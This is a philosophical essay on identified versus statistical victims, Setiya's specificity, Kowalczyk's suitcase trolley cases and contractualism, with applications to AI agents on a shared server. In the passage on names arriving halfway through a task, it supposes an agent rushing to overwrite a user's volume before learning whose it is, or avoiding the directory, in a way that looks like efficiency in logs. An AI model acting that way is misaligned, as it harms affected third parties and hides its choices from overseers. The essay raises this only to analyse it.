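Knowing a person's name wouldn't justify favoring them. Suppose the coast guard adds that the swimmer to the east is called Maria. It would be strange if that made it reasonable to let three people drown to save her. You could also invent a name, and use "Maria" to mean whoever is to the east. If names were enough, anyone could justify saving the few by naming them. Likewise, the server agent could call the owner of folder 17 "Ann" without learning anything more about that person.

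The view makes the most practical difference in charity. Setiya concluded in 2014 that donors need not always send their money where it saves the most lives, because it is rational to give priority to anyone. If concern for an individual depends on acquaintance, donors seem to have much less of that freedom. A donor may favour a neighbour she has met, but if she knows both sets of beneficiaries only from a leaflet, it is hard to see what would justify choosing the charity that saves fewer lives.

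### Having a reason and knowing that there is one

In *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights*, Setiya connects this view of acquaintance with a more general principle he calls specificity, on which it can be rational to respond more strongly to the facts that give us reasons than to the fact that such reasons exist.

Setiya (2016) first argued for specificity in *Retrospection*, appealing to the rationality of nostalgia, regret and affirmation, which is being glad that things went as they did. Suppose the patient with the temporary medical condition doesn't wait to conceive, and ten years later is glad of it when thinking of the boy who was born, of his terrible jokes and the way he sings in the bath. The patient knows that a child conceived later would have been healthier and would have had endearing habits too. But knowing that there would have been some such habits moves the patient less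 than this boy's particular habits do. If this isn't irrational, specificity is true.

The later argument, in *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights*, starts from Setiya's claim that ignorance of who will die matters to the ethics of killing. An agent who doesn't know who the victim will be still knows that someone will die and that facts about this person count against the act. If knowing that such facts exist had to move the agent exactly as much as knowing the facts themselves, this ignorance could make no difference. So if it does make a difference, specificity follows.

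Specificity conflicts with ordinary discounting. If an agent is sure that a reason of strength *s* exists, discounting gives that reason its full strength even if the agent doesn't know its content. Specificity allows the agent to respond to such an unknown reason with a lower strength of *k* × *s*, where *k* is less than 1.

Discounting reasons for lack of specificity would change a decision only when the agent knows the reasons on one side in detail but knows only that there are reasons on the other. Jill doesn't know whether the strong drug would kill Bea or cure her, so if she discounts, she should discount the reasons on both sides. The balance against the strong drug falls from 65 to 65*k*, and she still gives the weak one.

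The server agent is in that position. It knows what the manager wants the space for, but all it knows about Ann is that somebody will lose a month's work. Suppose the deletion would save the manager two days and set Ann back twenty. At full weight, her loss is ten times the manager's gain, so deletion would come out ahead only if the agent gave her loss less than a tenth of its full weight. Specificity doesn't settle how small *k* may be, which is a serious gap for anyone trying to use the principle.

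### What is acquaintance, and why should it matter?

Philosophers have not agreed on what acquaintance is, and Setiya treats explaining it as the main challenge for his view. Requiring people to have met face to face seems too strict, since two people who have written to each other every week for thirty years can surely love each other without ever having met. But counting anyone who has exchanged a few messages seems too loose, because call-centre workers would then be acquainted with every customer they deal with. It is also hard to say whether someone is acquainted with a swimmer they see only as a dot through binoculars, or with a stranger whose voice they hear over the radio for ten seconds.

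Adding detail to a description doesn't obviously turn it into acquaintance either. A biographer may know far more about a dead poet she never met than about her own brother-in-law. Still, readers do talk of loving people they have only read about. They may be speaking loosely, or a description may stop being schematic once it has enough detail. If so, knowing Ann differs from knowing *of* her only in degree.

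Setiya's summary of the chapter, on the philosophers' directory PhilPeople, says that he turns to Emmanuel Levinas to explain why acquaintance should carry any moral weight. Levinas was a French philosopher who wrote at length about the moral significance of the face-to-face relation. On this view, other human beings make distinctive claims on us because we relate to them in this way. This is a recognisable description of what it is like to look at somebody who needs help. A sceptic can accept it and reply that faces move people for many reasons, and that being moved by one person doesn't show that the others have a weaker claim.

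Fairness adds to the sceptic's case. If acquaintance justifies extra help, that help will go to the people a potential rescuer happens to meet, and the woman drowning out of sight will lose her chance through bad luck. She can still ask Pummer's question about why her life counted for so little. Pummer ends with a case in which a stranger drowns while looking into your eyes and three anonymous people drown far away. He leaves open whether you must save the one.

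Specificity can also give someone who plans ahead a reason to avoid seeing the person she is about to abandon, which is a strange thing for a sensible person to do. In the rescue team example, suppose a screen can show you live pictures of the swimmer to the east. Before switching it on, you intend to save the three, but you know that whichever face appears, it may become rational to save her instead. The pictures won't tell you anything new about her chances or how many people are in the water. So if you want to save the most people, you have a reason to leave the screen off.

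Setiya has a partial answer, because specificity is only a principle about what *can* be rational. You could switch on the screen, feel drawn to help the person whose face you see, and still rationally send the team west. That makes the principle easier to accept, but it also means the principle can't show that unidentified people must count for less. Setiya's claims about killing go further. *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights* concludes that a theory of rights must be partly a theory of personal acquaintance, which raises the question of what rights someone has against an agent that has never been acquainted with her.

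### An assistant's principal and everybody else

An AI system's duties to its principal are agent-relative, so, like a parent's duties to a child, they still apply when the system can't tell which of the people affected is its principal. Suppose two disks will fail tonight and a server agent has time to copy only one. The first disk holds six people's folders and the second holds four. One of the ten folders belongs to the manager, who is the agent's principal, and there is a 70 per cent chance that it is on the second disk. If everybody has the same amount to lose, the agent should copy the second disk only if loyalty gives the manager's folder an extra weight of more than five ordinary folders, which is a lot.

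An AI system usually knows people outside the conversation only through descriptions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives examples of how a system can affect them, such as a change to shared code that alters a colleague's work or a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. Setiya's account seems to offer only weak support for giving these people less weight than the user on the grounds that the system knows its user and merely knows of them. The account concerns human beings and their relations with one another, so applying it to software requires inference.

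The system may not be acquainted with its user. If acquaintance requires something like meeting face to face, a program that reads text is acquainted with no one, and the manager has no advantage over Ann. If exchanging messages is enough, the manager has an advantage, but so does any outsider who writes in, including one trying to manipulate the system. A company that wants its assistant to treat outsiders fairly is unlikely to want their treatment to depend on whether they have written in.

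Developers decide how much an assistant should favour its user before any conversation has begun, when they know neither the users nor the outsiders. Like the person sending the rescue team, they can't favour people because they know them. They need a reason they could give to both groups, and they have a fairly good one. People need help from someone who is on their side, and an assistant that divided its efforts equally among everyone would never finish any one person's task.

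This reason supports loyalty in how an assistant directs its effort, but it is a much weaker justification for imposing losses. A father may save his own child ahead of two strangers, but few people think he may drown the two strangers to save her. Likewise, the server agent may copy the manager's disk first if loyalty tips the balance, but it needs some further justification to delete other people's work to make room for the manager's. Uncertainty about what outsiders want should be handled separately. If the agent isn't sure that anyone still needs folder 17, it should multiply the possible loss by the probability that someone does. It then has no reason to discount the loss again because the owner is anonymous.

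Human agents have had these two sets of duties for centuries, and lawyers have written down many of the results. According to Shi and DiFranzo, Riedl and Desai argued in 2025 that computer scientists' accounts of agents include too little about loyalty and relations with third parties. Both are central to the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An estate agent owes loyalty to the seller and mustn't secretly take money from a buyer. But if she lies to a buyer about cracks in the foundations, she can be liable even if the seller told her to lie. She owed that honesty to whoever came to see the house, so it doesn't matter that she couldn't have named the buyer when she took the job.

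A buyer can find out about the cracks and sue, but someone harmed by an AI agent may never learn that it did anything. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers, documents and other sources about such agents to see which safeguards were clearly visible to a reader. They found monitoring records in 37 of them, a way to recover from a wrong action in two, and a way for people to challenge an action in only one. The agents may have better safeguards than these sources disclose. Still, a manager can object to what the server agent has done, while Ann can't object to a deletion she hasn't heard about, so the agent has a reason to take more care over her folder before it acts. Shi and DiFranzo accordingly want human attention concentrated on the moments before an action that is hard to reverse or that affects people other than the user.

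## May an agent harm someone if that improves everyone's chances beforehand?

Many of the examples that support constraints against harming people involve harming some people to benefit others. When a father drowns two strangers to save his daughter, for example, the strangers stand to gain nothing. But when an agent can't tell who will be harmed and who will benefit, harming one person may improve everyone's prospects beforehand, including those of the person it will harm.

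Kowalczyk (2022), in *People in Suitcases*, studies this kind of choice by adapting the footbridge case, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone topples a bystander from a bridge into its path. Many people think toppling the bystander would be wrong. In Kowalczyk's version, Opaque Footbridge, A, B and C are each inside a suitcase. Two suitcases lie on the track and the third is on the bridge. Somebody has just shuffled them, so nobody knows who is in which. You can push a lever that drops the suitcase on the bridge in front of the trolley, which will kill the person inside and save the other two.

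If you leave the lever alone, two of the three people die, so each has a 2/3 chance of death. If you push it, one dies, so each has a 1/3 chance. (The philosopher Caspar Hare's original has six people, and pushing cuts each person's chance from 5/6 to 1/6.) Pushing improves everyone's prospects, so the ex ante Pareto principle favours it. Transparent Footbridge is the same except that everyone knows who is where. If A is on the bridge, pushing raises A's chance of death from 0 to 1 and lowers B's and C's from 1 to 0.

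In these figures, all deaths count as equally bad for the person who dies. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that dying because a surgeon has seized you for your organs is markedly worse than dying of organ failure after a long illness. Kowalczyk replies that even if dying as a means of saving others is in some way worse, an accidental death can be just as bad on balance.

### Five views of the two cases

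| View | Opaque Footbridge | Transparent Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| There are no constraints | Push | Push |
| Constraints lapse when everyone's prospect improves | Push | Don't push |
| Constraints always apply | Don't push | Don't push |
| Hare's view | Push | Either is permissible |
| Setiya's view | Either is permissible | Don't push |

Kowalczyk calls the views in the first three rows permissivism, ex-ante deontology and ex-post deontology. A permissivist reasons that pushing saves one more life in both cases, whether or not we know who is on the bridge. Permissivists need not be consequentialists, since they can allow people to do less than the best, such as keeping some of their money for themselves.

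Ex-ante deontology has a rationale that many defenders of constraints accept. Robert Nozick wrote that a person sacrificed for others "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". That is true of A in Transparent Footbridge. In Opaque Footbridge, however, each person gets an extra one-in-three chance of survival, so it is unclear what the constraint would protect them from.

An ex-post deontologist will answer that there is somebody in the suitcase on the bridge, and that pushing the lever kills that person. Harman (2015) describes one way to develop this answer in a review of Hare's book *The Limits of Kindness*. Hare imagines that you are alone on a boat with Amy, Brian or Celia, but you can't tell which, because your passenger is taped up in a gorilla suit. The other two will die slowly on a distant island unless you kill your passenger painlessly and burn the body as fuel.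 Killing the passenger gives Amy, Brian and Celia each a 2/3 chance of survival. But suppose you call the passenger "Sam". Killing Sam doesn't give Sam a 2/3 chance of survival. Whether an invented name can matter this much is part of a wider puzzle about descriptions.

Hare thinks that anyone who really cared about Amy, Brian and Celia would kill the passenger, and that a captain who holds back must have a self-centred wish not to be a killer. Setiya answers the general form of this charge in an article that the blog post *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017) discusses with approval. He points out that when you should not harm one person to benefit others, you generally should not want anyone else to do it either. A wish about what strangers do can't be a wish to avoid being a killer yourself. This answers the charge of selfishness, but an onlooker who hopes the captain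 will hold back still has to explain why caring about Amy means wanting her to face the worse odds.

### Adding up choices that affect one person

*Should We Wish Well to All?* (Hare, 2016) argues for pushing by starting with individuals. When you are dealing with one person, it is fine to do what is best for that person in expectation, and dealing with many people one at a time can add up to dealing with a group.

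Kowalczyk illustrates the argument with a second track beside the first, with its own trolley, bridge and three suitcases in matching positions, all full of sand. Button *a* moves A from wherever A is to the same position on the second track, and buttons *b* and *c* do the same for B and C. Pressing any button also topples the suitcase on the second bridge, which stops the second trolley whatever the suitcase contains.

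Button *a* affects only A. If A is on the first bridge, the button moves A to the second bridge, and A falls to their death. If A is on the first track, the button moves A to the second track, where the falling suitcase stops the trolley in time. A is twice as likely to be on the track as on the bridge, so pressing the button cuts A's chance of death from 2/3 to 1/3. It therefore seems you should press it. The same reasoning applies to *b* and *c*. But pressing all three buttons kills one person and saves two, the same result as pushing the lever in Opaque Footbridge. If each press is right, it is hard to see how pushing the lever could be wrong.

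*Save the Five*, a reply to Taurek, starts from a similar premise, that we should improve one person's chance of survival if we can do so without affecting anyone else. It argues that, with few further assumptions, this implies we should save the many rather than the few.

Kowalczyk agrees with Hare that you should push the lever but thinks this argument for it fails, because whether you should press *a* may depend on what you will do afterwards. Suppose you know that if you press *a* you will also press *b* and *c*, and that if you don't press *a* you will press nothing. Your choice about *a* then determines whether everyone's chance of death is 1/3 or 2/3. This is the same choice as whether to push the lever, so anyone who objects to pushing the lever will object to pressing *a* for the same reason. Hare therefore can't simply assume that you should press each button whatever you do later.

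### Lives that cannot be ranked

Hare doesn't think you must push in Transparent Footbridge. He says that once you know who is where, your reasons for and against pushing may be incommensurable, meaning that neither set is stronger but they aren't equally strong either.

Hare's earlier article *Take the sugar* (2010) describes cases where a person is undecided between two options and stays undecided after one is slightly improved. If the options were exactly equal, the improvement would make that one better. In an example from Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Limits of Kindness*, you would rather rescue Andy in two and a half hours than in three, but you have no preference between rescuing Andy in two and a half hours and rescuing Ben in three. Hare thinks that knowing the rich detail of people's lives leads to this kind of indecision, and he says that a policy of not intervening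 is then as good a tie-breaker as any. When you can't connect those details with positions on the track, the better odds determine the choice.

But you could know in advance that you would have no preference once the suitcases were open, whoever turned out to be on the bridge, so it might seem reasonable to have no preference now. Hare calls this view Deferentialism, because it allows you to defer to your better-informed self. He calls his own view Prospectism, which says you should prefer the option with the better prospects, and he admits that choosing between the two views is a difficult, open problem. He prefers Prospectism because in an opaque case you have some reason to take the better odds and no reason to take the worse ones. The reviewer objects that Prospectism treats a conflict between people you can't tell apart as no conflict at all.

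Setiya's objection to the appeal to incommensurable lives is more damaging. He points out that the ethics of Transparent Footbridge would be the same if the three people were perfect duplicates of one another, or if you had just met them and knew nothing about them. In those versions no rich differences would prevent a ranking, so Hare's explanation would no longer protect the person on the bridge. Harman notices the same consequence in the book, where Amy is safe from the captain only if he knows enough about her. When most people say that she has a right not to be killed, they don't mean a right that depends on how much he knows about her.

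According to Kowalczyk, Setiya argues in *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights* that if you had to push in the opaque case, you would also have to push in the transparent one. Since you must not push in the transparent case, you don't have to push in the opaque one. Setiya still thinks you may push in the opaque case, because it is hard to weigh a person's interest in surviving against the value of their autonomy. He adds that paternalistic intervention is easier to justify for a relative or close friend. Kowalczyk replies that the ethics of the opaque case would seem to be the same if A, B and C were children too young to be autonomous, or were your own friends and family.

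Ordinary discounting can't explain why the transparent and opaque cases should differ. Lazar's *In dubious battle* considers two ways for deontologists to deal with uncertainty about killing: a threshold like the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt", which Lazar rejects, and building constraints into decision theory. In Opaque Footbridge, pushing will certainly kill somebody. Suppose each death counts as 1 and killing adds a further *k*. In the transparent case, the reasons against pushing weigh 1 + *k* and the reasons against leaving the lever alone weigh 2, so you should push only if *k* is less than 1. In the opaque case, each person has a one-in-three chance of being the one you kill. The reason against killing each of them weighs (1 + *k*)/3, so the three reasons together again weigh 1 + *k*.

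We can reach different verdicts only by adding something to the calculation. Ex-ante deontologists add that a constraint no longer applies when the gamble was in the victim's interest. On Setiya's view of specificity, an agent would be allowed to respond less strongly to a reason when it knows only that the reason exists.

### Starting to push and then stopping

Kowalczyk's main objection to ex-ante deontology is that it goes wrong when the agent learns something partway through acting. In Case One it is noon, and nobody knows who is in which suitcase. Everyone will look out of their suitcases by one o'clock, and the trolley will arrive at a quarter past. The lever is rusty, so it will work only if you start pushing now and keep pushing until the trolley comes. If you stop at one, the person on the bridge will see you and be mildly traumatised by realising how close they came to a terrible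 death. You can also walk away at noon.

At noon pushing is in everyone's interest, so an ex-ante deontologist starts to push. At one o'clock the agent learns that the person on the bridge is, say, A. Pushing is no longer in A's interest, so the constraint applies and the agent stops. The two people on the track still die, and A is worse off than if the agent had walked away at noon. The agent could have predicted this, because the same thing would have happened with B or C on the bridge.

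Kowalczyk thinks that reversing your own decision so predictably is irrational, and that hurting someone for nothing by doing so is immoral. It also violates a principle he calls Sequential Pareto, under which you may not follow a course of action that leaves someone worse off if another available course was certain to have the same outcome without that harm. Hare's view has a similar problem, since it requires you to push at noon and allows you to stop at one. Setiya's view allows you to push at noon and then requires you to stop. Both views let you avoid the pointless trauma, but Kowalczyk thinks that permitting it is bad enough.

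The obvious remedy is to look ahead, which decision theorists call sophisticated choice. At noon you predict that you will stop at one, so starting to push would give everyone a 2/3 chance of death and a 1/3 chance of mild trauma. Walking away gives everyone the same chance of death, but a 1/3 chance of surviving unharmed. You should therefore walk away to avoid the needless trauma.

### Acting before you find out

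Looking ahead gives a worse result in Case Two. The lever now works instantly, and you have to stay until one. You can push at noon, or wait until one and decide once everyone has looked out. If you push at noon, the two survivors will have to listen to the dying person's screams for an hour, which will mildly traumatise them, whereas pushing at one will spare them this.

An ex-ante deontologist who looks ahead knows that they would refuse to push at one o'clock, so waiting leaves everyone with a 2/3 chance of death. Pushing at noon cuts that chance to 1/3, but the survivors will be traumatised by the screams. As long as the trauma is slight, pushing at noon is better for everyone, so the agent does it. One person dies and two are traumatised. If the agent had instead waited an hour and then pushed, one person would have died and nobody would have been traumatised.

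The agent also acts early so that they can decide without knowing who is on the bridge. Leaving a screen off to avoid seeing a drowning stranger's face may harm nobody, but here the agent's ignorance harms two people. Avoiding information can be sensible when it might mislead you. In Case Two the information is accurate, and the agent avoids it only because of what they would do if they had it.

A follower of Hare has the same incentive. Suppose that people who find their reasons incommensurable toss a fair coin. If they wait until one o'clock, each person's chance of death is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/2. If they push at noon, it is 1/3. Hare had already argued that a better-informed self need not give the right advice to an earlier self who knows less. Kowalczyk accepts that this could justify ignoring the later self's opinion, but denies that it makes sense to make a special effort to avoid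 becoming that later self.

Someone might object that the agent shouldn't use the noon odds, because the facts will be known in an hour. Kowalczyk answers with a version of the case in which a chance mechanism shuffles the suitcases between noon and one. At noon, nobody could discover who will be on the bridge, because it isn't yet settled.

### Keeping to the morning's plan

An agent could avoid both problems by sticking to the plan that was best for everyone at the start. This is called resolute choice. Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, defended an exception to the ban on killing that works the same way.

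Thomson imagines six track workmen whose positions for the day are set by lottery. That afternoon a runaway trolley heads for five of them, and a bystander called Bloggs can turn it onto a side track where the sixth is working. Before the lottery, each man's chance of surviving such an episode is 5/6 if Bloggs will turn the trolley and 1/6 if he won't. Once the trolley is coming, the man on the side track has every reason to object. Thomson thinks that Bloggs may turn it anyway. The workmen had better odds that morning only if Bloggs would turn the trolley even when the man on the side track objected.

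Nobody asked the workmen, and Thomson doesn't rely on the claim that they would have agreed. She thinks the morally relevant fact is the reason they would have agreed, which is that the policy was to every workman's advantage.

The exception applies only when a policy improves everyone's chances beforehand. If some of the men were "Beam Fitters", who always work alone, a policy of turning trolleys towards lone workers would make their odds worse, and Bloggs could not justify turning the trolley by saying that the policy had improved every man's chances that morning. A surgeon also may not cut up one healthy person to save five who need organs, because this would lower healthy people's chances, and those who looked after themselves would be put at risk to save those who didn't.

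In Case Two, a resolute agent waits until one o'clock, sees who is on the bridge and pushes. Nobody has to listen to an hour of screaming, and the agent has no reason to avoid the information. In Case One, the agent keeps pushing to the end. Kowalczyk presents Thomson as saying that you *should* push, but in her book Thomson says only that Bloggs *may* turn the trolley. He may also do nothing or toss a coin, although a policy of tossing coins would have given each workman, in the morning, only an even chance of survival.

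Kowalczyk thinks this solution makes too much depend on the past. Suppose that in 1990 you foresaw that you would face a footbridge case involving A, B and C in 2020. If you didn't foresee who would be on the bridge, pushing was in everyone's interest in 1990, so you, as a resolute agent, should push in 2020. If you did foresee it, you should not push. It is hard to believe that A's life could depend on how detailed a thirty-year-old prediction was.

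Thomson wanted history to count. She complained that someone who ignores how the six men came to be on the tracks is treating the world as if it had begun five minutes ago. But it is hard to say how far back to look. In the transplant case, she says that there is no time at which healthy adults don't know they are healthy, and that it doesn't matter what children would say. That would be a good answer if she were relying on consent. Newborns can't consent, but they have chances of survival, and a policy of taking organs might improve those chances. She would have to rely on her other points, about carelessness and about how people want to die.

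Resolute choice also threatens the intuition that made people believe in constraints. If there may always have been an earlier time when toppling this bystander was in everyone's interest, then we can't tell that it is wrong just from the situation on the bridge.

### The timer

None of this is a problem for someone who would never push the lever. Kowalczyk argues against them with the Timer Case. There are two tracks again, but a timer now controls who moves to the second track, and you can stop it at any of four times.

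| When you stop the timer | Who moves | Chance of death for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Nobody | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, and mild trauma for the survivor |
| 12:30 | A, B and C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 13:00 | A and B | 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 13:30 | A | 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 |
| Never | Nobody | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 |

The argument's first premise is that when an option affects only one person, you should choose what gives that person the best prospect. Its second is that you expect to act rightly later if you have acted rightly so far. We then work backwards from 13:30, when you should stop the timer because that helps A and affects nobody else. At 13:00 you know this, so stopping now differs from waiting only in that it helps B, and you should stop then too. At 12:30 the same reasoning applies to C.

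At 12:00 you know that if you let the timer run, you will stop it at 12:30 and everyone will have a 1/3 chance of death. That is equivalent to pushing the lever in Opaque Footbridge, which an ex-post deontologist refuses to do. The alternative is to stop the timer immediately, but then two people die and the survivor is mildly traumatised. Two people would also have died if you had never stopped the timer, but without the trauma.

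An ex-post deontologist could refuse to help at one of the later steps. Kowalczyk calls this "causal fetishism", meaning caring more about how a death comes about than about the only person whose prospects are at stake. Someone who denies A a better chance at 13:30 can't say that they care about A, whereas someone who won't topple A in Transparent Footbridge can.

### What a defender of constraints can still answer

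The assumption about one person is hard to reject outright. Thomson describes a man called Edward, unconscious under a fallen tree, who will certainly die unless a doctor amputates his leg and will probably live if she does. If Edward has no special objection, such as a religious one, the doctor may operate because it is to his advantage, even though he might still die. Somebody who rejected the assumption in all cases would have trouble explaining why she may operate. They might instead reject it only where the act turns a person into a means of saving others. When B joins A on the second track, for example, B may end up in the suitcase that falls and saves A. The problem with this reply is that if B hadn't moved, a suitcase of sand would have saved A just as well.

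The defender has a better answer to Case Two. Sequential Pareto compares courses of action with the same outcome, and Kowalczyk treats pushing at noon and pushing at one as the same apart from the trauma. But a deontologist may think that killing A at one, when A has looked out and plainly has nothing to gain, wrongs A in a way that killing an unknown person at noon doesn't. The two courses would then differ in another way that matters. But two people would suffer for an hour so that the agent could avoid that wrong, which makes the old complaint that deontologists care too much about keeping their own hands clean seem fair. The answer doesn't work in Case One, where neither course uses anyone's death as a means, but looking ahead already deals with that case.

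Bruno's worry about rights that depend on the agent's evidence also applies here. If the constraint protects A only after one o'clock, then opening the suitcases gives A a right not to be killed, even though A was on the bridge all along.

Actual consent might give Thomson's exception firmer limits. In *What is a Right?*, Setiya (2025) explains rights in terms of reasons that come from rational consent. If A, B and C had actually agreed at noon to the use of the lever, the agreement would have a date and named parties, so nobody would need to search the past for a moment when everyone stood to gain. It would still be unclear whether A could withdraw at one o'clock, as a patient can on the way to surgery. An agent that can't identify the people it affects also often can't ask for their consent.

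Other defenders say that constraints have no deeper explanation. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* describes their view that a person's claim not to be harmed by others is simply stronger than their claim to be protected from harm. The essay criticizes such views and calls this one somewhat uninformative. The view does at least avoid making A's protection depend on what people know.

Kowalczyk's last case, the Shuffle Case, shows that some of the trouble has causes other than ignorance. Everyone can see who is where, but the people change places. A is on the bridge first, then B, then C, then briefly A again. At different times you can either leave, which stops the shuffle and lets the two people on the track die, or topple whoever is on the bridge. Suppose a deontologist accepts killing someone only when the outcome is better for some people and worse for nobody. Toppling C is then better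 than waiting for A to return, since C dies either way and B survives. But leaving while C is on the bridge is better than toppling C, because you kill nobody. Toppling B is better still, since B dies either way and A survives. The comparisons go in a circle, and a deontologist who reasons backwards through them leaves at the very start, which needlessly traumatises A.

Kowalczyk concludes that we should give up constraints, and that deontology is the view that fails to take individuals seriously. Giving up constraints means toppling A in Transparent Footbridge while A looks at you. Many people are more confident that this is wrong than of any principle about sequences of choices, and they can reasonably reject one of those principles instead of constraints. They still have to say which one, and rejecting any of them has drawbacks.

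### When the names arrive halfway through a task

People often find out whom they are affecting after they have started. A hospital committee may write a rule for rationing beds months before it meets a patient the rule excludes. The same could happen to an agent on the shared server. Suppose that at noon a storage fault damages two of three users' volumes. Both will be lost by evening unless the agent overwrites the third, undamaged volume with recovery data. The user directory is down until one, so the agent can't yet tell whose volume is whose. Overwriting the undamaged volume cuts each user's chance of losing everything from 2/3 to 1/3.

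At one o'clock the directory comes back online and shows that the undamaged volume is Ann's. Thomson's exception covers the case only if the sole change is that it is now clear who will lose. If the directory also shows that the other two users have complete backups, the noon calculation was wrong, and the agent should stop if it still can, whatever its view of constraints. Thomson makes a similar point about a patient called Frank. It may be permissible on Monday to plan to operate on him on Tuesday, but impermissible to go ahead if his ailment has changed by then.

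The agent needs to decide beforehand whether it would stop if it learned nothing new except Ann's name. If it would, and stopping halfway would leave Ann with a damaged volume and the other two users with nothing, it should not start, for the same reason that the person with the rusty lever should walk away. But if the overwriting takes only a minute, an agent that expects to refuse once it knows the name has an incentive to finish before the directory comes back, or to put off looking at it. This might look like efficiency in the logs. A developer could remove the incentive by giving the agent a rule that doesn't change when a name appears, or could require it to wait for the directory whenever waiting leaves the users no worse off. Requiring it to wait would prevent the haste, but the agent would still have to decide what to do once it knew the name.

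An agent that carries on at one o'clock, as Thomson would allow, looks just like an agent that is destroying Ann's work for the sake of two other people. The manager could tell them apart only from a record, made at noon, of the odds each user faced. Without that record, an agent could excuse almost any harm by claiming that everybody once stood to gain from it. The record would also have to show that the policy really did improve everybody's odds. If the rule is always to overwrite the least-used volume, then users on long leave are in the same position as the Beam Fitters, and the policy was never to their advantage.

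## Do identified people have stronger claims than statistical people?

In Kowalczyk's suitcase example, everyone is in the same position, so the agent can improve all their chances at once. More often an agent has to choose between a person it can identify and a group in which someone unknown will be hurt. A utilitarian compares the expected losses and ignores who can be identified. The choice is harder for people who think that small harms to many can't add up to outweigh a large harm to one person, because they have to decide how much weight to give a claim when nobody knows whose it is. Most of them have worked on the problem within T. M. Scanlon's contractualism.

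In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so an act must be justifiable to each person individually. An objection is unreasonable if every alternative would burden someone else much more heavily. In his best-known example, Jones is lying in a television transmitter room, suffering extremely painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Each of the millions of viewers has a small complaint, but no one would suffer their combined annoyance, so Jones's complaint is the strongest and we must rescue him.

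### A million children

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) imagines a virus that will kill a million young children unless they all get the same vaccine, chosen from three. The leg vaccine is certain to save every child but will permanently paralyse one of each child's legs. With the chancy vaccine, each child has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise escapes unharmed. The gene vaccine fully protects 999,000 children but does nothing for the other 1,000, who have an unusual genotype and whose names the doctors know.

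*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) values a healthy life at 10, a life with one paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. If we have to choose between the leg vaccine and the gene vaccine, a child with the genotype would lose 8 points with the gene vaccine, while any other child would lose only 2 with the leg vaccine. Contractualists therefore choose the leg vaccine, even though 999,000 children would be better off with the gene vaccine.

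Ex post and ex ante contractualists disagree about the chancy vaccine. Ex post contractualists consider how people will end up. Some child is practically certain to die and so lose the 8 points the leg vaccine would have given, so they again favor the leg vaccine. Ex ante contractualists measure each child's complaint by the child's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. The chancy vaccine is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to every child and the leg vaccine is worth 8, so no child has a complaint against the chancy one. Scanlon took the ex post view in his book, but he has since changed his mind and credited Frick's work.

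Like Hare, Frick argues from the case of one person. If a child called Clara were the only one at risk, we would surely give her the chancy vaccine, and if she then died, she would have no complaint against our choice. If 999,999 other children with the same prospects were also at risk, the ex post view would give Clara a complaint if she died, even though nothing about her own situation had changed. The only difference is that if she had survived, some other child would probably have died. On the reading in Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019), Frick thinks the ex post view is aggregation in disguise, since it combines the complaints of different people in different possible worlds.

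### When the doctors lose the list

About a thousand children will die with either vaccine, but ex ante contractualists accept the chancy vaccine and reject the gene vaccine. Rüger asks what they should say about a case in between. The doctors have tested all the children and know that the gene vaccine will not work for exactly 1,000 of them. Before they can tell anyone the results, the database breaks down, and nobody can match a result to a child. These children are in the same position as Ann on the shared server.

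| Alternative to the leg vaccine | What each child can expect from it | Ex ante choice | Ex post choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chancy vaccine | 9.99 for everyone | Chancy vaccine | Leg vaccine |
| Gene vaccine, names known | 0 for 1,000 children, 10 for the rest | Leg vaccine | Leg vaccine |
| Gene vaccine, names lost | 9.99 for everyone | Gene vaccine | Leg vaccine |

Without the list, an ex ante contractualist can accept the gene vaccine, because it gives every child the same prospect as the chancy vaccine. Frick accepts something close to this. If a test could identify the doomed children but would be extremely expensive, he thinks we may use the vaccine without testing and tell each child that it was very likely to help, given the information we could reasonably afford. If the test were simple and free, we would have to use the leg vaccine. So if genetic tests became cheaper, a permissible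 vaccination programme could become wrong, and a minister who favoured the programme would have a reason not to fund research into cheaper tests.

Rüger argues that names can't matter this much. Suppose there are two gene vaccines, each of which will fail a different thousand children, and nobody knows which children are in either group. We have no reason to prefer either vaccine, so we pick one at random. Technicians then restore a database that names the children our chosen vaccine will fail. Rüger thinks we clearly should not switch to the other vaccine, since that would hold a second lottery for no reason and favour the listed children over another thousand whose names we happen not to have. Ex ante contractualists seem committed to switching, because the listed children now face certain death and nobody faces more than a small risk from the other vaccine.

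He develops the point with a case in which a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will shoot either at the last box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25. Those have thicker glass, which will crack and leave each occupant slightly but permanently disfigured, at 9.5 on the same scale. If you can see that Zeta is in the last box, contractualists agree that you must save her. But suppose the boxes are opaque, so that each hostage is equally likely to be in the last one. Shooting at the last box then gives each hostage an expected 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. Shooting at the others gives each of them 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5, or about 9.52. Ex ante contractualists must therefore tell the villain to kill whoever is in the last box.

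The answer depends on the number of hostages. With 21, the two options are equal, and with any more, the person in the last box dies. A utilitarian would set the same threshold, because twenty losses of half a point add up to one loss of ten. When everyone has the same chance of being in every position, improving each person's prospect is the same as increasing the total. Frick describes his approach as counting the numbers without aggregating, and each hostage, thinking only of herself, would indeed choose the shot at the last box. But contractualists set out to protect Jones from the football viewers, and Zeta loses that same protection here just because the glass is painted.

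### Doomed and luckless victims

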